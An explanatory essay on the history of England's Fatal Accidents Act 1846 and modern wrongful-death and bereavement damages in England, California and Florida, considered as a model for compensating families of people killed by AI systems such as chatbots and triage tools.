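# Wrongful-death claims by dependants as a model for compensating families of people killed by AI systems

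## What is a dependants' claim, and why was it created in 1846?

A dependants' claim, which lawyers more often call a wrongful-death claim, lets certain relatives of a dead person recover their own losses from whoever wrongfully caused the death. If a careless driver kills a father, his widow and children can claim the money and support he would have given them. The claim comes from statute, and the first such statute in English law was the Fatal Accidents Act 1846, often called Lord Campbell's Act after the peer who steered it through the House of Lords. Other common-law countries (those whose law descends from England's) soon copied it, and its central formula is still in force in England.

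Families now bring claims of this kind against companies that build and sell artificial intelligence, for example after the suicide of someone who had been confiding in a chatbot. The legal wording they rely on goes back to a debate about railways and coal mines, and the choices Parliament made then still determine much of what helps or hinders a family today.

A wrongful-death claim is brought for the benefit of the dead person's dependants, who are the relatives or partners listed in the statute. A survival claim is the dead person's own claim for losses before death, which the estate continues. If a man dies after a month in hospital following a crash, the survival claim covers his pain and lost wages during that month, while the wrongful-death claim covers the support his children would have received from his wages over the next fifteen years.

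### The rule in Baker v Bolton

Before 1846 the family of someone who died in an accident had neither claim. In the leading case, a man sued the proprietors of a stagecoach in 1808 after an accident threw him and his wife from its roof and she died of her injuries. Lord Ellenborough, the judge, told the jury that they could compensate the husband for his own bruises, and for the loss of his wife's company and his distress about her, but only up to the moment of her death. A death "could not be complained of as an injury" in a civil court, according to the summary of *Baker v Bolton and others*. The husband won £100, according to Casemine's *Baker v Bolton & Ors*.

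The common law blocked claims over a death in two ways, as Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland bar, explains. The dead person's own claim ended with the death, so the estate could not sue, and no one else could sue for harm that the death had caused them. The rule also spread to the United States, where the Massachusetts court in *Carey v. Berkshire Railroad* (1848) quoted Ellenborough and treated his words as "decisive against" the claims before it.

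Railway accidents made the result hard to defend, because one crash could injure some people and kill others. In October 1841 a train accident near Haywards Heath in Sussex injured a Dr Carpue and killed his servants. Carpue sued the railway company and won, according to a local newspaper report of the trial reproduced in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020). The servants' families could not sue the company over the deaths.

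### Deodands against the railways

Before 1846, when someone died in an accident, a coroner (the local officer who investigates deaths) held an inquest with a jury, which could declare the object or animal that had caused the death a "deodand", a thing given to God. The owner then forfeited it, or paid the value that the jury put on it, to the Crown or to a local landowner who held the Crown's right.

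Juries used this power loosely. In *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, the legal scholar Kirton-Darling describes a case from Bedford in 1272, when a man climbed a ladder to work on a church, went into the belfry after two pigeons, and fell to his death through an opening. The jury declared the ladder a deodand and valued it at sixpence, though he had not fallen from it. Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury wanted to punish a prior who had taken the ladder without permission. Nearly six centuries later, a London jury imposed a deodand of £10 on a steam carriage that had run into a silversmith's shop. The Spectator reported that the jurors wanted to show that they thought such machines dangerous on common roads.

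The sums imposed on railway companies grew fast. A law magazine of 1841, quoted by Kirton-Darling, recorded that they rose during 1840 to £500, £800 and then £2,000. The £2,000 award followed a collision at Harrow, on the London and Birmingham line, which killed two railwaymen. The jurors blamed the driver, Joseph Simpson, who was among the dead, but The Spectator reported that they also criticised the directors for keeping a man with a record of recklessness, appointing unqualified drivers, and giving printed instructions to men who could not read. The jurors had made a finding against a company's management at a time when the victims' families could not get one from any civil court.

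None of that money was meant for the families. An agent of the lord of the manor attended the Harrow inquest and claimed the £2,000 for his master. There was also a risk that a company might not pay. The Spectator reported that a juror at an inquest on another line that year had heard that the directors did not intend to hand over "a shilling". The coroner at Harrow, Thomas Wakley, was also a radical member of Parliament. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, he later told the Commons that he had taken the jury's document to the Attorney General and a leading barrister before it went to court, and that both had said it was sound. The Court of Queen's Bench nevertheless rejected it.

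The best-known case came a year later, early on Christmas Eve 1841, when a Great Western goods train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The Spectator reported that it was carrying thirty-seven passengers, mostly stonemasons and their wives. Their carriages were between the engine and a long line of heavy wagons, which crushed them when the engine stopped. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth in hospital. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, defended the order of the train because passengers at the back would have been exposed to a collision from behind. The first jury still blamed the company for putting the passengers so near the engine and for not watching the cutting closely enough, and set a deodand of £1,000. A second jury, sitting on the ninth death, added £100.

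*The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each. People then petitioned the lord of the manor, Robert Palmer, who wrote to the paper that he might have no right to the money. The courts overturned both awards and the company paid neither, though Kirton-Darling records that it paid some hospital bills for the injured.

Some bereaved families did better. In 1825 one London widow received a deodand of £50 on a coach and horses, and another received £10 on a cask of ginger. In 1833 a jury apparently used the threat of a deodand to make a shipowner support a widow. But this help depended on the goodwill of jurors, landowners and officials, and widows had no legal right to it.

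### The bills of 1845 and 1846

Two months after the Sonning accident, the MP William Ewart asked whether the government would remove the anomaly that injured railway passengers could claim compensation but the families of those killed could not. According to Hansard, the Attorney General knew of no such plan. In 1845 Lord Lyttelton introduced a compensation bill, which reached a Commons committee. Hansard records that one member urged that it proceed together with a bill to abolish deodands that the Lords had just sent to the Commons. Neither bill became law that year.

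Lord Campbell, a former Attorney General, brought both bills back to the Lords on 24 April 1846. According to Hansard, he argued that a man could sue if a coach proprietor or railway company negligently broke his leg, but nobody could sue if worse negligence killed him. Campbell attributed this to a doctrine that life was too valuable for any court to price. He added that when a killing was also a serious crime, English law merged the private wrong into the public one. He said Scotland and foreign countries had no such difficulty.

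Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, attacked the doctrine itself. He argued that because the courts could not award an infinite sum for a life, they awarded nothing, and so treated life as both priceless and worthless. This is a good argument against refusing all damages, but it does not settle how much to pay or for which losses. The Commons discussed amounts when it debated the bill in July.

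Campbell also warned the peers that he had heard railway companies would fight the bill in the Commons, where one company alone could muster eighty votes. This was hearsay from the bill's own sponsor, but many MPs did own railway shares, and the 1845 attempt had failed. At the third reading in May, he joked that a railway company would be very sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's limb, since he could sue, but "would not care one farthing" if it killed him.

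Hansard reports that in the same debate Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, explained why the two bills belonged together. He considered deodands a barbarous remnant but also the only existing security against reckless killing, so he thought Parliament could not decently abolish them without putting something in their place. Pairing the bills was also politically useful, because railway companies disliked the prospect of claims from families but wanted to be rid of inquest juries that could impose a £2,000 deodand on a locomotive.

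The extent to which railways prompted the Act is disputed. Donal Nolan, an Oxford tort scholar, argues that the immediate catalyst was the wish to protect families after mining accidents, according to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Nolan on the Fatal Accidents Act* (2017). The Commons debate of 22 July gives his argument some support, since the hardest practical questions there concerned collieries. Railways seem to explain the fight over deodands and the organised opposition better than they explain the Act as a whole.

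In that July debate Sir Frederic Thesiger, a senior Conservative lawyer, proposed a simpler reform. Parliament could let the executor (the person who administers a will) sue as the dead person could have done and pay the damages into the estate, which was in substance a survival claim. The Attorney General objected that the dead man's creditors would take their share before his widow and children received anything. Parliament kept to a claim for the family's own benefit, and did not add a general survival claim until 1934.

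The bill made liable the party who had "caused" the death, and Sir James Graham, until recently Home Secretary, questioned who that would be in a mining accident. In the northern coalfields, he said, fatal accidents nearly always began with the neglect of some ignorant and badly paid worker, and some explosions had killed about ninety people. He asked whether the owners would have caused those deaths, and whether each partner in a pit would have to face eighty or ninety lawsuits. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief law officer, replied that the bill left the grounds of liability as they were, so whoever would have had to pay an injured survivor would have to pay the family. Sir George Grey, Graham's successor, agreed that the aim was to extend existing liability to fatal cases, not to shift it from one party to another. This settled Graham's question about the bill's wording but did not help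 a family find out which partner, manager or workman was liable.

Stuart Wortley, the only member who spoke up for deodands, argued that an inquest gave the poor cheap and quick compensation, while a lawsuit was slow and risky. Kirton-Darling recounts that he also feared families would end up suing a railway servant who was "a man of straw", with no money to pay them. The Attorney General immediately dismissed this second concern, with some reason, since the law already made employers liable to injured passengers for the carelessness of their staff.

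Both bills passed the Commons on 11 August, as Hansard's *House Of Commons* minutes show. The Commons had made one substantive change, which was to divide the money among close family rather than give it to the next of kin. Graham thought "next of kin" could cover a remote relative abroad who had lost nothing. Campbell accepted the change on 21 August and predicted, according to Hansard, that large awards would teach careless railway companies a lesson. The deodands bill received royal assent on 18 August and the compensation bill on 26 August.

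### The Act, clause by clause

The Act has only seven sections, all printed in the Titanic Inquiry Project's *Lord Campbells Act*. Lawyers submitted them as evidence in the American hearings on the shipowner's liability after the *Titanic* sank.

**Section 1** creates the liability. The preamble, which vLex's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* reproduces with the section, states that no one could then sue a person for wrongfully causing a death. The section applies to a death caused by "wrongful act, neglect, or default", meaning harmful conduct, a failure to take care, or a failure to do what the law requires. It also sets a derivative condition: the wrong must be such as "would, if death had not ensued, have entitled the party injured" to sue. A court therefore asks whether the person could have won damages if he had survived with injuries. If so, the family can claim from whoever would have owed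 him those damages. Otherwise it has no claim, however badly it needs the money, and many railway workers' families failed on this ground. The section allows the claim even where the killing was a felony, which removed the obstacle that Campbell had described.

Under **Section 2**, the claim is for the benefit of the wife, husband, parent and child of the dead person. The executor, or an administrator if the deceased left no will, brings the action on their behalf. The jury may give damages "proportioned to the injury resulting from such death" to each of those relatives, and it decides their shares. Damages therefore depend on what each relative has lost, so two deaths in one crash can cost a company very different amounts. This had troubled the Attorney General, who imagined a railway accident that killed both an artisan on weekly wages and a man with £10,000 a year. The section does not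 specify whether grief counts as an "injury", but in 1858 a court held that only financial loss did.

Section 3 allows only one action for each death, which must be started within twelve months of the death. The defendant therefore faces one trial and one total award of damages, and relatives who stay out of that action cannot start another. Section 4 requires the plaintiff to tell the defendant at the outset whom the claim is for and what losses it covers.

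**Section 5** defined "person" to include companies, so a family could sue the railway itself. It extended "parent" to grandparents and step-parents, and "child" to grandchildren and stepchildren, but left out brothers, sisters and unmarried partners. An article of the early 1860s in Charles Dickens's weekly magazine, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, pointed out that a niece wholly supported by her uncle would get nothing if a railway killed him. **Sections 6 and 7** brought the Act into force at once, excluded Scotland, which had its own law on the subject, and let Parliament amend the Act in the same session.

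Many poor families could not afford the legal process of appointing an executor, and without one nobody could sue under the 1846 Act. An amending Act of 1864 let the relatives sue in their own names if there was no executor, or if the executor had not sued within six months.

By then the model had spread. The Province of Canada passed its own version in July 1847, which is available in the British North America Legislative Database. New South Wales followed that October with *An Act for compensating the Families of Persons killed by Accidents*. The text on NSW Legislation matches the first five sections of the English Act almost word for word. In England, the *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* replaced the old statute but kept its formula, including the phrase "if death had not ensued".

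### From one railway company to several AI companies

Because of the derivative condition, the Act does not set its own standard of fault. Courts apply the rules that would have governed the victim's own claim if the victim had survived. Today, the family of someone killed by a product or service usually relies on one of two sets of rules.

Negligence is carelessness that the law treats as a wrong. The family must show that the defendant owed the dead person a duty to take reasonable care not to harm them, breached that duty, and caused the death by doing so. Under strict product liability, the family does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective (broadly, less safe than people are entitled to expect) and that the defect caused the death. Strict product liability of this kind did not exist in 1846. Parliament introduced it in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which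 the official notes to the *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* list among the statutes that modify the wrongful-death claim, so families can use it too.

Either route needs a defendant, and several companies may be involved in an AI system. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A foundation-model developer trained the general-purpose model inside the tool, perhaps without hospitals in mind. An application developer built the tool on that model, wrote its instructions and sold it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The nurse who types in the symptoms is the user. A patient who dies after the tool ranks his case as minor is an outsider, someone the system affects but who never used it.

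One party can also have several of these roles. A company that trains a model and offers it to the public as its own chatbot is the foundation-model developer, the application developer and the deployer. The person who dies may be the user or someone the user kills.

A family suing a Victorian railway rarely had to work out which of several companies was responsible. The railway company usually owned the track, ran the trains, wrote the rules, and hired both the driver and the signalman. The article in Dickens's weekly could therefore argue that a recent crash at Kentish Town, blamed on a nineteen-year-old signalman earning fourteen shillings a week, was the fault of the company that had made him work fifteen and a half hours straight. The signalman and the directors belonged to the same company, so a court could make it pay for the faults of both. The law largely prevented claims against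 firms further up the supply chain. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), an injured mail-coach driver lost his case against the contractor who was supposed to keep the coach in repair, because the contractor's agreement was with the Postmaster General, not with him.

Parliament thus wrote its formula for cases in which the family could already name the wrongdoer, who in a railway case was usually one company with the money to pay. Graham's colliery, with its many partners, was an exception in 1846. Having several possible defendants may be normal after a death that involves an AI system, because one company may have trained the model, another built the product and a third deployed it, while a user typed the prompt. It may then be unclear which of them is "the person who would have been liable if death had not ensued".

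## Who can claim after a death today, and for how much?

Once a family has identified a company that would have been liable to the person who died, the amount the company owes depends mostly on whom that person was supporting. In England, it can owe several hundred thousand pounds for the death of a working parent, but may owe little more than funeral costs for the death of a single 25-year-old.

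### The list of dependants

The *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* governs these claims in England and Wales, and it covers many more kinds of dependant than the 1846 Act did. They include current and former spouses and civil partners, all ancestors and descendants, and siblings, uncles, aunts and their descendants. Stepchildren count as children, and in-laws count as blood relatives. Anyone the deceased treated as a parent is also covered.

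To claim, an unmarried partner must have been living with the deceased as a spouse at the time of the death and for at least two years before it. Sharing a mortgage does not remove this requirement. If the deceased brought up a partner's child, that child counts as a dependant only if the couple were married or in a civil partnership.

The rules on who brings the action have hardly changed since 1864, but the family now generally has three years from the death to start it, instead of one.

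### How grief dropped out of the claim

A relative on the list must also have suffered a loss that the law recognises. The 1846 Act left open whether grief was an "injury", and in *Blake v Midland Railway* (1852) a court that included Lord Campbell decided that it was not.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canadian Pacific Railway Company v Robinson* (1887) explains the reasoning behind this rule more fully. Patrick Flynn had died after an accident while unloading a machine at the railway's workshops. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider the anguish of Flynn's widow and daughter, and they awarded the widow $2,000 and the daughter $1,000. The Supreme Court followed *Blake* and ordered a new trial. Justice Taschereau objected to "an estimation of her tears sighs and sorrows in pounds shillings and pence". He argued that if juries could price grief, no court could call a verdict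 excessive, because it would have nothing to compare the verdict with. The Chief Justice added that nobody could work out how to divide the sum between the mother and each child.

Taschereau also made a more technical argument. A family could not sue if the injured man had settled his claim before he died. The man could hardly have settled for his wife's future grief, so Taschereau reasoned that the statute could not have been meant to cover it. The argument is ingenious, but it would also rule out compensation for her lost housekeeping money, which he had not settled for either. The worry about unpredictable juries is more persuasive, but a fixed sum would also deal with it, and Parliament eventually chose one.

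*Franklin v The South Eastern Railway Company* (1858) established what families could still claim after the limits set in *Blake*. An old and infirm father was paid 3s 6d a week for work that he could do only with his son's help. The son died, and the court held that damages should reflect a "reasonable expectation of pecuniary benefit" from the son's continued life. The father had no legal right to the help and the son had never given him any wages, but the help was worth money and would probably have continued.

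The House of Lords confirmed in *Taff Vale Railway v Jenkins* (1913) the rule that dependants could recover nothing for injured feelings. Dickens's weekly had already reported that the "wounded heart of the widow or child" did not count, in an article reproduced by Dickens Journals Online.

Under Franklin's test, a benefit can count even if the family had never received it before, according to *Claims for Wrongful Death* (1999), a report by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law. In one case a daughter recovered the money her parents would probably have put towards her wedding. But the benefit must come from the family relationship, not from business. When the wife in a professional dancing couple died, her husband could not recover his lost income as a dancer, although they had earned more as a couple than they could separately.

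### A fixed sum for bereavement

Parliament made one exception to the financial rule in 1982, when it created bereavement damages, then set at £3,500. The sum is now £15,120, and the bereavement section of the *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* had no outstanding changes in August 2026. Claimants do not have to prove grief. The award goes to a husband, wife or civil partner, to an unmarried partner who meets the two-year test, or to the parents of a child under 18 who never married or entered a civil partnership. If the child's parents were not married, only the mother can claim. If two people qualify, they share one award.

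Children cannot claim the bereavement award when a parent dies. The Law Commission's 1997 consultation paper gives the original reasons. In 1973 the Commission opposed having judges inquire into degrees of grief, and it found it hard to see the award as a comfort to an infant who had never known the parent. Ministers added that a child would usually receive substantial damages for lost support anyway.

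The age limit for parents is strict. In *Doleman v Deakin* (1990), a young man suffered severe head injuries at 17, never regained consciousness, and died less than a month after his eighteenth birthday. His parents argued that he was for all practical purposes dead from the day of the accident. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the parents received no bereavement award.

Other parts of the United Kingdom pay more. Batey reports in *Bereavement Damages* that Northern Ireland raised its fixed sum to £19,700 in December 2025. Scottish courts have no fixed sum and look at each relationship. APIL's *Fairness for families*, a campaign document by an association of claimants' lawyers, describes a Scottish case in which a boy received £25,000 after the death of his grandfather, who had taken him to school and looked after him while his mother worked. The boy would have received nothing for his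 grief in England.

### Putting a price on lost support

In most large claims, nearly all the money is for lost support. Courts take the value of the support the dependants would have received each year and multiply it by a "multiplier", which starts as the number of years the support would have lasted. Courts then reduce this number because the family receives a lump sum it can invest, and because the support might have ended early.

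Courts can calculate the annual figure by adding up every benefit the deceased provided, but more often they take the deceased's earnings after tax and subtract what the deceased spent only on themselves. The Law Commission explains that, by convention, courts treat the dependants in an ordinary family as losing three-quarters of the deceased's after-tax earnings while the children need support, and two-thirds afterwards. If the surviving partner also works, the court applies the fraction to the couple's joint income and then subtracts the survivor's own earnings.

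Courts set the multiplier using the Ogden tables, which a group of lawyers and actuaries under Sir Michael Ogden first published in 1984. The tables allow for life expectancy and a discount rate, the return above inflation that the family should be able to earn on the money. A lower rate means a larger award, because the family needs more capital to produce the same income. Courts used a rate of 4.5 per cent until the House of Lords reduced it to 3 per cent in *Wells v Wells*, on the assumption that claimants would invest in safe index-linked government stock. The Lord Chancellor now sets the rate, which has been 0.5 per cent in England and Wales since January 2025.

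For many years courts counted the multiplier from the date of death, not the date of trial, which could leave a family with very little for the future. In *Corbett v Barking, Havering and Brentwood Health Authority*, a mother had died after giving birth. The trial judge chose a multiplier of 12, but eleven and a half years had already passed, so her son had only six months of future support left. The Court of Appeal raised the multiplier to 15, which left him three and a half years. The Supreme Court changed the rule in *Knauer v Ministry of Justice* (2016), and courts now calculate future losses from the date of trial.

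Unpaid work counts as support too. If a parent who looked after the children dies, the court may ask what a nanny or housekeeper would cost. If a relative gives up a job to help, the court may use the lost wages instead. In one case an aunt left her job as a traffic warden to bring up three children, and the court based the award on her salary. These measures are all inexact, because a nanny does not fully replace a parent and a parent often does several jobs at once.

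Claims for care can be very large when the dependants are disabled. In 2026 the High Court valued the claim of two adult sons with learning disabilities at £1,501,588, according to Solicitors Journal's *Burgess v Sikorski*. Their mother had cared for them until a council vehicle hit her. The total included fees for the professionals appointed to manage the sons' affairs. The court deducted 30 per cent for the mother's share of the fault, leaving about £1.05 million. Clyde & Co's *Fatal Accidents Act dependency claims* (2026) treats the case as one of two recent High Court decisions that show judges are willing to modestly extend what can be claimed where dependants would otherwise lack what they need.

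Under the Act, courts must also ignore benefits that come to the family because of the death. A widow who collects £200,000 from a life insurance policy can still claim all her lost support. But the court must first be satisfied that there is a loss. The Law Commission's consultation paper gives the example of a rich man who lived off his investments. If his wife inherits them all, she has the same income as before, so there may be no lost support to claim.

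### Three deaths compared

Suppose a mother of 40 died, leaving two children and a partner with no income. She earned £40,000 a year after tax and would have worked for another 28 years. The younger child would have needed support for another 12 years. The calculation below uses a discount rate of 0.5 per cent and treats the whole loss as lying in the future.

| Period | Support lost each year | Multiplier | Total |
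|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 years | £30,000 (three-quarters) | 11.65 | £349,500 |
| Next 16 years | £26,667 (two-thirds) | 14.48 | £386,100 |
| All 28 years | | 26.13 | £735,600 |

A court would reduce the award to reflect the chance that she would have died early or lost her job. A reduction of a tenth would leave the family with about £662,000. The partner could also claim £15,120 for bereavement, and the family could claim for the funeral and for the childcare and housework she did.

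The total in the table is sensitive to the assumptions. With the 3 per cent discount rate that applied in 1999, it would fall to about £541,000. With today's rate but a partner earning £20,000 after tax, it would be about £581,000. If the couple had never married and had lived together for only a year before her death, the partner would have no claim, and the court would value only what the children had lost.

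Suppose the person killed was a 16-year-old schoolboy with no job. His parents can claim £15,120 between them if they were married, or his mother can claim it alone if they were not. If the funeral cost £5,000, the total claim is £20,120.

The parents of a 16-year-old schoolboy would probably get nothing for lost support. The daughter in the *Taff Vale* case was also 16, but she had nearly finished her apprenticeship as a dressmaker, so it was reasonable to expect she would soon help her parents. In 1921 a court refused a similar claim for a child of three because it would have had to guess too much about the future. A schoolboy today is somewhere between these two cases, and few British parents can show they were counting on a teenager's future wages.

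If the person killed was a single woman of 25 with a good job and nobody relied on her for money, her parents are on the Act's list of dependants but have lost no financial support. They get no bereavement damages either, because she was over 18. They can recover the £5,000 for the funeral. If she had been giving them £200 a month, they could also claim for that, although the court would allow for the chance that the payments would have stopped when she married. A multiplier of five would give them £12,000.

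Her estate may also have a survival claim, but if she died at once there is no pain or lost pay to claim for.

Her parents would have received much more before 1983. The estate could then claim the earnings the dead person would have saved in the "lost years" after the death, and the parents of a single person usually inherited the money. In *Gammell v Wilson* (1982), the parents of a man of 22 stood to gain far more than they had lost by his death, a result Lord Diplock called neither sensible nor just. A defendant could also have to pay twice for the same earnings, once to the estate and once to the dependants. Parliament therefore abolished the estate's claim to these earnings in 1982. This removed the windfall, but it also meant that wrongdoers usually paid very little for the death of a young single person.

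Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, Adam Raine, 16, and Zane Shamblin, 23. If the three had died in England and a company had been liable, the parents of the two teenagers could have received a bereavement award, but Shamblin's parents could not.

### What the Law Commission wanted to change

The Law Commission examined most of these rules in its 1997 consultation paper, which received 99 responses. The Commission preferred to reform the existing claim. The legal scholar S. M. Waddams had suggested replacing the Act by letting the estate recover everything, including the lost years, and leaving dependants to claim from the estate. That would be simpler, and it resembles what Thesiger proposed in 1846, but it would revive the problem in *Gammell*, where the money went to people who had not lost it.

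Its 1999 report recommended adding a general category to the list of dependants, covering anyone the deceased was wholly or partly maintaining. This would have helped the partner of twenty-three months and the child of an unmarried partner. Nearly all respondents supported the change.

The Commission also thought some families received too much. When a court assesses a widow's damages, it must ignore her remarriage, even if she has already married a richer man. Parliament introduced this rule in 1971 to spare widows from distressing questions about their prospects. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah called it "one of the most irrational pieces of law 'reform' ever passed by Parliament". The rule is also lopsided, because it does not protect widowers, and a court can still consider the widow's remarriage when it values her children's claims. The Commission proposed that courts consider an actual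 marriage or engagement but not speculate about anything else.

It also proposed narrowing the rule on ignored benefits. Courts would still have ignored charity, insurance, survivors' pensions and inheritances, but the state would have recovered its social security payments from the wrongdoer. About 60 per cent of those who answered the question on social security agreed, and 27 per cent disagreed.

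Some respondents opposed paying bereavement damages at all. They could argue that money cannot measure grief, that everyone is bereaved eventually, and that some claims would be bogus. Most respondents wanted to keep the award. The Commission thought much of the anger about it arose because families mistook a small fixed sum for the value of a life or the wrongdoer's punishment. It saw the award as limited compensation for grief and for the loss of the person's care, guidance and company. That purpose is clearer, but it makes the short list of claimants harder to defend, since a child of ten plainly loses a parent's guidance.

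The Commission proposed extending eligibility to children, brothers, sisters, fiancés and long-term partners, and removing the age limit for parents. Each would receive £10,000, rising with inflation, with a maximum total of £30,000 per death. *Bereavement damages and why the law needs to change*, by Bolt Burdon Kemp, a law firm that acts for claimants, reports 90 per cent support for awards to children.

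The Commission did not expect the reforms to add much to insurance premiums. Figures from the 1970s suggested that about 4,500 payments a year were for deaths, compared with 210,500 for injuries. The Commission also pointed out that when a claim is refused, the bereaved bear the cost of the death.

Governments adopted little of this. *The Damages for Bereavement (Variation of Sum) (England and Wales) Order 2002* raised bereavement damages to the recommended £10,000 but did not link them to prices. The government later consulted on letting more people claim (Liability Risk and Insurance, *Government launches consultation on civil law on damages*). It published a draft bill in 2009, but the next government dropped it in 2011.

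The main change to the list came through the courts. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that excluding unmarried partners from bereavement damages was incompatible with human rights law, according to Deka Chambers' *Increase in Bereavement Award* (2020). The government then added partners who met the two-year test, but Kingsley Napley (2020) reported that it refused to consult on wider reform. Parents of adult children are still excluded. On 1 May 2020 the award rose from £12,980 to £15,120, the first increase in seven years, according to *Changes to Bereavement Damages Awards from 1 May 2020* (Parker, Williams and Allchorne, 2020).

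### California and Florida

American law also began by limiting families to financial losses. In 1913 the US Supreme Court followed the English reading of Lord Campbell's Act when it interpreted a federal statute on the deaths of railway workers. State statutes govern most other deaths, including those in the chatbot cases, and many states now allow claims for some non-financial losses too.

Section 377.60 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the claim to the spouse or domestic partner and the children. If the dead person had no surviving descendants, it extends to whoever would inherit without a will, which for a single person usually means the parents. The parents do not have to show that they relied on their child for money. The statute allows whatever damages are "just", and juries can award money for the loss of love, companionship and moral support. They cannot award anything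 for grief, a fine distinction that the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Krouse v Graham* (1977).

Florida's Wrongful Death Act is more direct, allowing a spouse to recover for mental pain and suffering, as well as the parents of a child under 25. Parents of an older child can also recover for it if there are no other survivors. The dead person's children can do so if they are under 25, or at any age if there is no surviving spouse. Neither state sets a general fixed sum like England's. The parents of the single woman of 25, who would receive only the funeral costs in England, could therefore ask an American jury for a large award.

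Punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, add to the differences between jurisdictions. English law does not allow them in wrongful-death or survival claims. California does not allow them in an ordinary wrongful-death claim, but the estate can seek them in a survival claim if the person lived for even a short time after the injury. Florida allows them in the wrongful-death claim, usually up to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. Where these damages are available, a family's lawyers have a reason to look for evidence that a company knew of a danger and ignored it, even if the financial loss is small.

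Florida's statute has also had an exception that barred parents from recovering damages for their own pain when a child aged 25 or over died through medical negligence. In 2025 the governor vetoed a bill to repeal it. If a hospital's AI triage tool contributed to such a death, the parents might have a more valuable claim against the tool's developer than against the hospital, unless the court treated the developer's mistake as medical negligence too.

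## Can the family claim if the person who died could not have sued?

In England, the family usually cannot claim if the person who died could not have sued. Under the derivative condition, a widow's claim depends on the one her husband would have had if he had survived, even if she is on the list of dependants and has lost the family's whole income. If he had signed that claim away, or the law never gave him one, she gets nothing. Victorian employers were the first to benefit from this rule, and AI companies now use some of the same arguments.

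### The families of railway workers

Courts had begun to restrict workers' claims nine years before the Act. Charles Priestley, who worked for a Lincolnshire butcher, broke his thigh when his master's overloaded van gave way. A jury awarded him £100, but in *Priestley v Fowler* (1837) the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger, the chief judge, warned that liability of this kind would reach "an alarming extent". He said a master might have to pay a footman hurt by a drunken coachman, or a servant whom the chambermaid had put in a damp bed. He thought a servant who disliked the risk could refuse the job.

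*Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850) applied this reasoning to claims under the new Act. Hutchinson worked for the railway and was travelling on duty in one of its trains when it collided with another, killing him. Baron Alderson held that a man who took a job accepted its ordinary risks. These included carelessness by his fellow workers, provided that the company had taken care to hire competent people. Hutchinson's family could not sue over his death because he could not have sued if he had only been injured.

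Under this rule, known as "common employment", a passenger's widow might recover full damages after a collision and the guard's widow nothing, even if the same signalman's mistake had killed both men. Its defenders argued that wages rose with danger and that workers were best placed to watch one another, but a guard on a moving train could hardly watch a signalman several miles up the line. The court considered only the risks the guard had accepted, even though his children had accepted none.

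Parliament narrowed the rule of common employment in the Employers' Liability Act 1880, which let railway workers sue over mistakes by the people in charge of signals, points and trains. Some employers responded by having workers sign away their rights under the Act. In *Griffiths v Earl of Dudley* (1882), a colliery worker had agreed to rely on a benefit club, to which his employer contributed, instead of claiming under the Act. He died in an accident and his widow sued, but the court held that his agreement bound her too. Parliament did not abolish common employment until 1948, when it also made contracts of this kind void. A longer list of dependants or more generous damages would not have helped these families, because the workers themselves could not have sued.

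### Settling before death

A railway passenger named Read accepted money from the Great Eastern Railway to settle his injury claim, and later died of his injuries. In *Read v Great Eastern Railway* (1868) the court rejected his widow's claim. Read could not have sued again if he had lived, and Mr Justice Lush did not think Parliament had meant to make a wrongdoer "pay twice over".

The rule is still law, and it can leave a family with a loss that nobody has compensated. Wendy Thompson's doctor told her that a lump in her breast was benign, and the mistake was discovered too late to save her. In 2000 she settled her claim for £120,000. Her lawyers believed that her husband and two daughters could bring their own claim after her death, so the settlement included nothing for the earnings she would lose by dying early. In *Thompson v Arnold* (2007) the High Court held that the settlement barred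 the family's claim. The doctor's solicitor had noticed Thompson's lawyers' mistake and said nothing, and the judge held that the solicitor had no duty to point it out.

A dying claimant can avoid this problem by claiming for the lost years, or by asking for provisional damages, which allow a further award if the claimant's condition gets worse. Under the Damages Act 1996, provisional damages do not prevent a later claim by the family.

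Suppose a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian, who accepts £20,000 in full settlement and dies two months later from a blood clot caused by the injury. In England his family could not claim. In California they probably could, because courts there treat the relatives' claim as separate from his. The state's Supreme Court held in *Earley v Pacific Electric Railway* (1917) that a man's settlement of his own claim did not bind his heirs. California's statute has no equivalent of the English words "if death had not ensued".

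### Terms of service in England

Most people who use a chatbot have agreed to a contract, usually by clicking a button. OpenAI's terms for American users have included a minimum age, a ban on certain uses, a cap on liability (the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous year) and an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court. These terms matter mainly when the dead person was the user, because a pedestrian or hospital patient who never used the system has not agreed to them.

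Under the reasoning in *Griffiths*, a user's waiver would have bound the family. Parliament has since removed most of this risk. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding or restricting its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now does the same for contracts with consumers. The user could therefore have sued despite the waiver, so the family can too. For defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also expressly protects dependants from any contract term that limits the producer's liability. A company cannot easily avoid the 2015 Act by choosing foreign law, because the Act's rules on unfair terms still apply to a consumer contract closely connected with the United Kingdom.

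A company might argue instead that a user who read a warning had accepted the risk. This argument would usually fail too, because under the 2015 Act a person does not accept a risk merely by agreeing to, or knowing about, a term that excludes liability for negligence. The warning could still count as evidence. If a chatbot's terms tell users not to rely on it for medical advice, a judge might find that the company had taken some care, or that a user who relied on the chatbot for that advice had not.

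The same applies to age limits and forbidden uses. A company can close the account of a 12-year-old who lied about his age, but it may still be liable if its product injures him, particularly if it had good reason to expect children to use it. English law also protects children from most contracts they make, except those for necessaries and some that benefit them.

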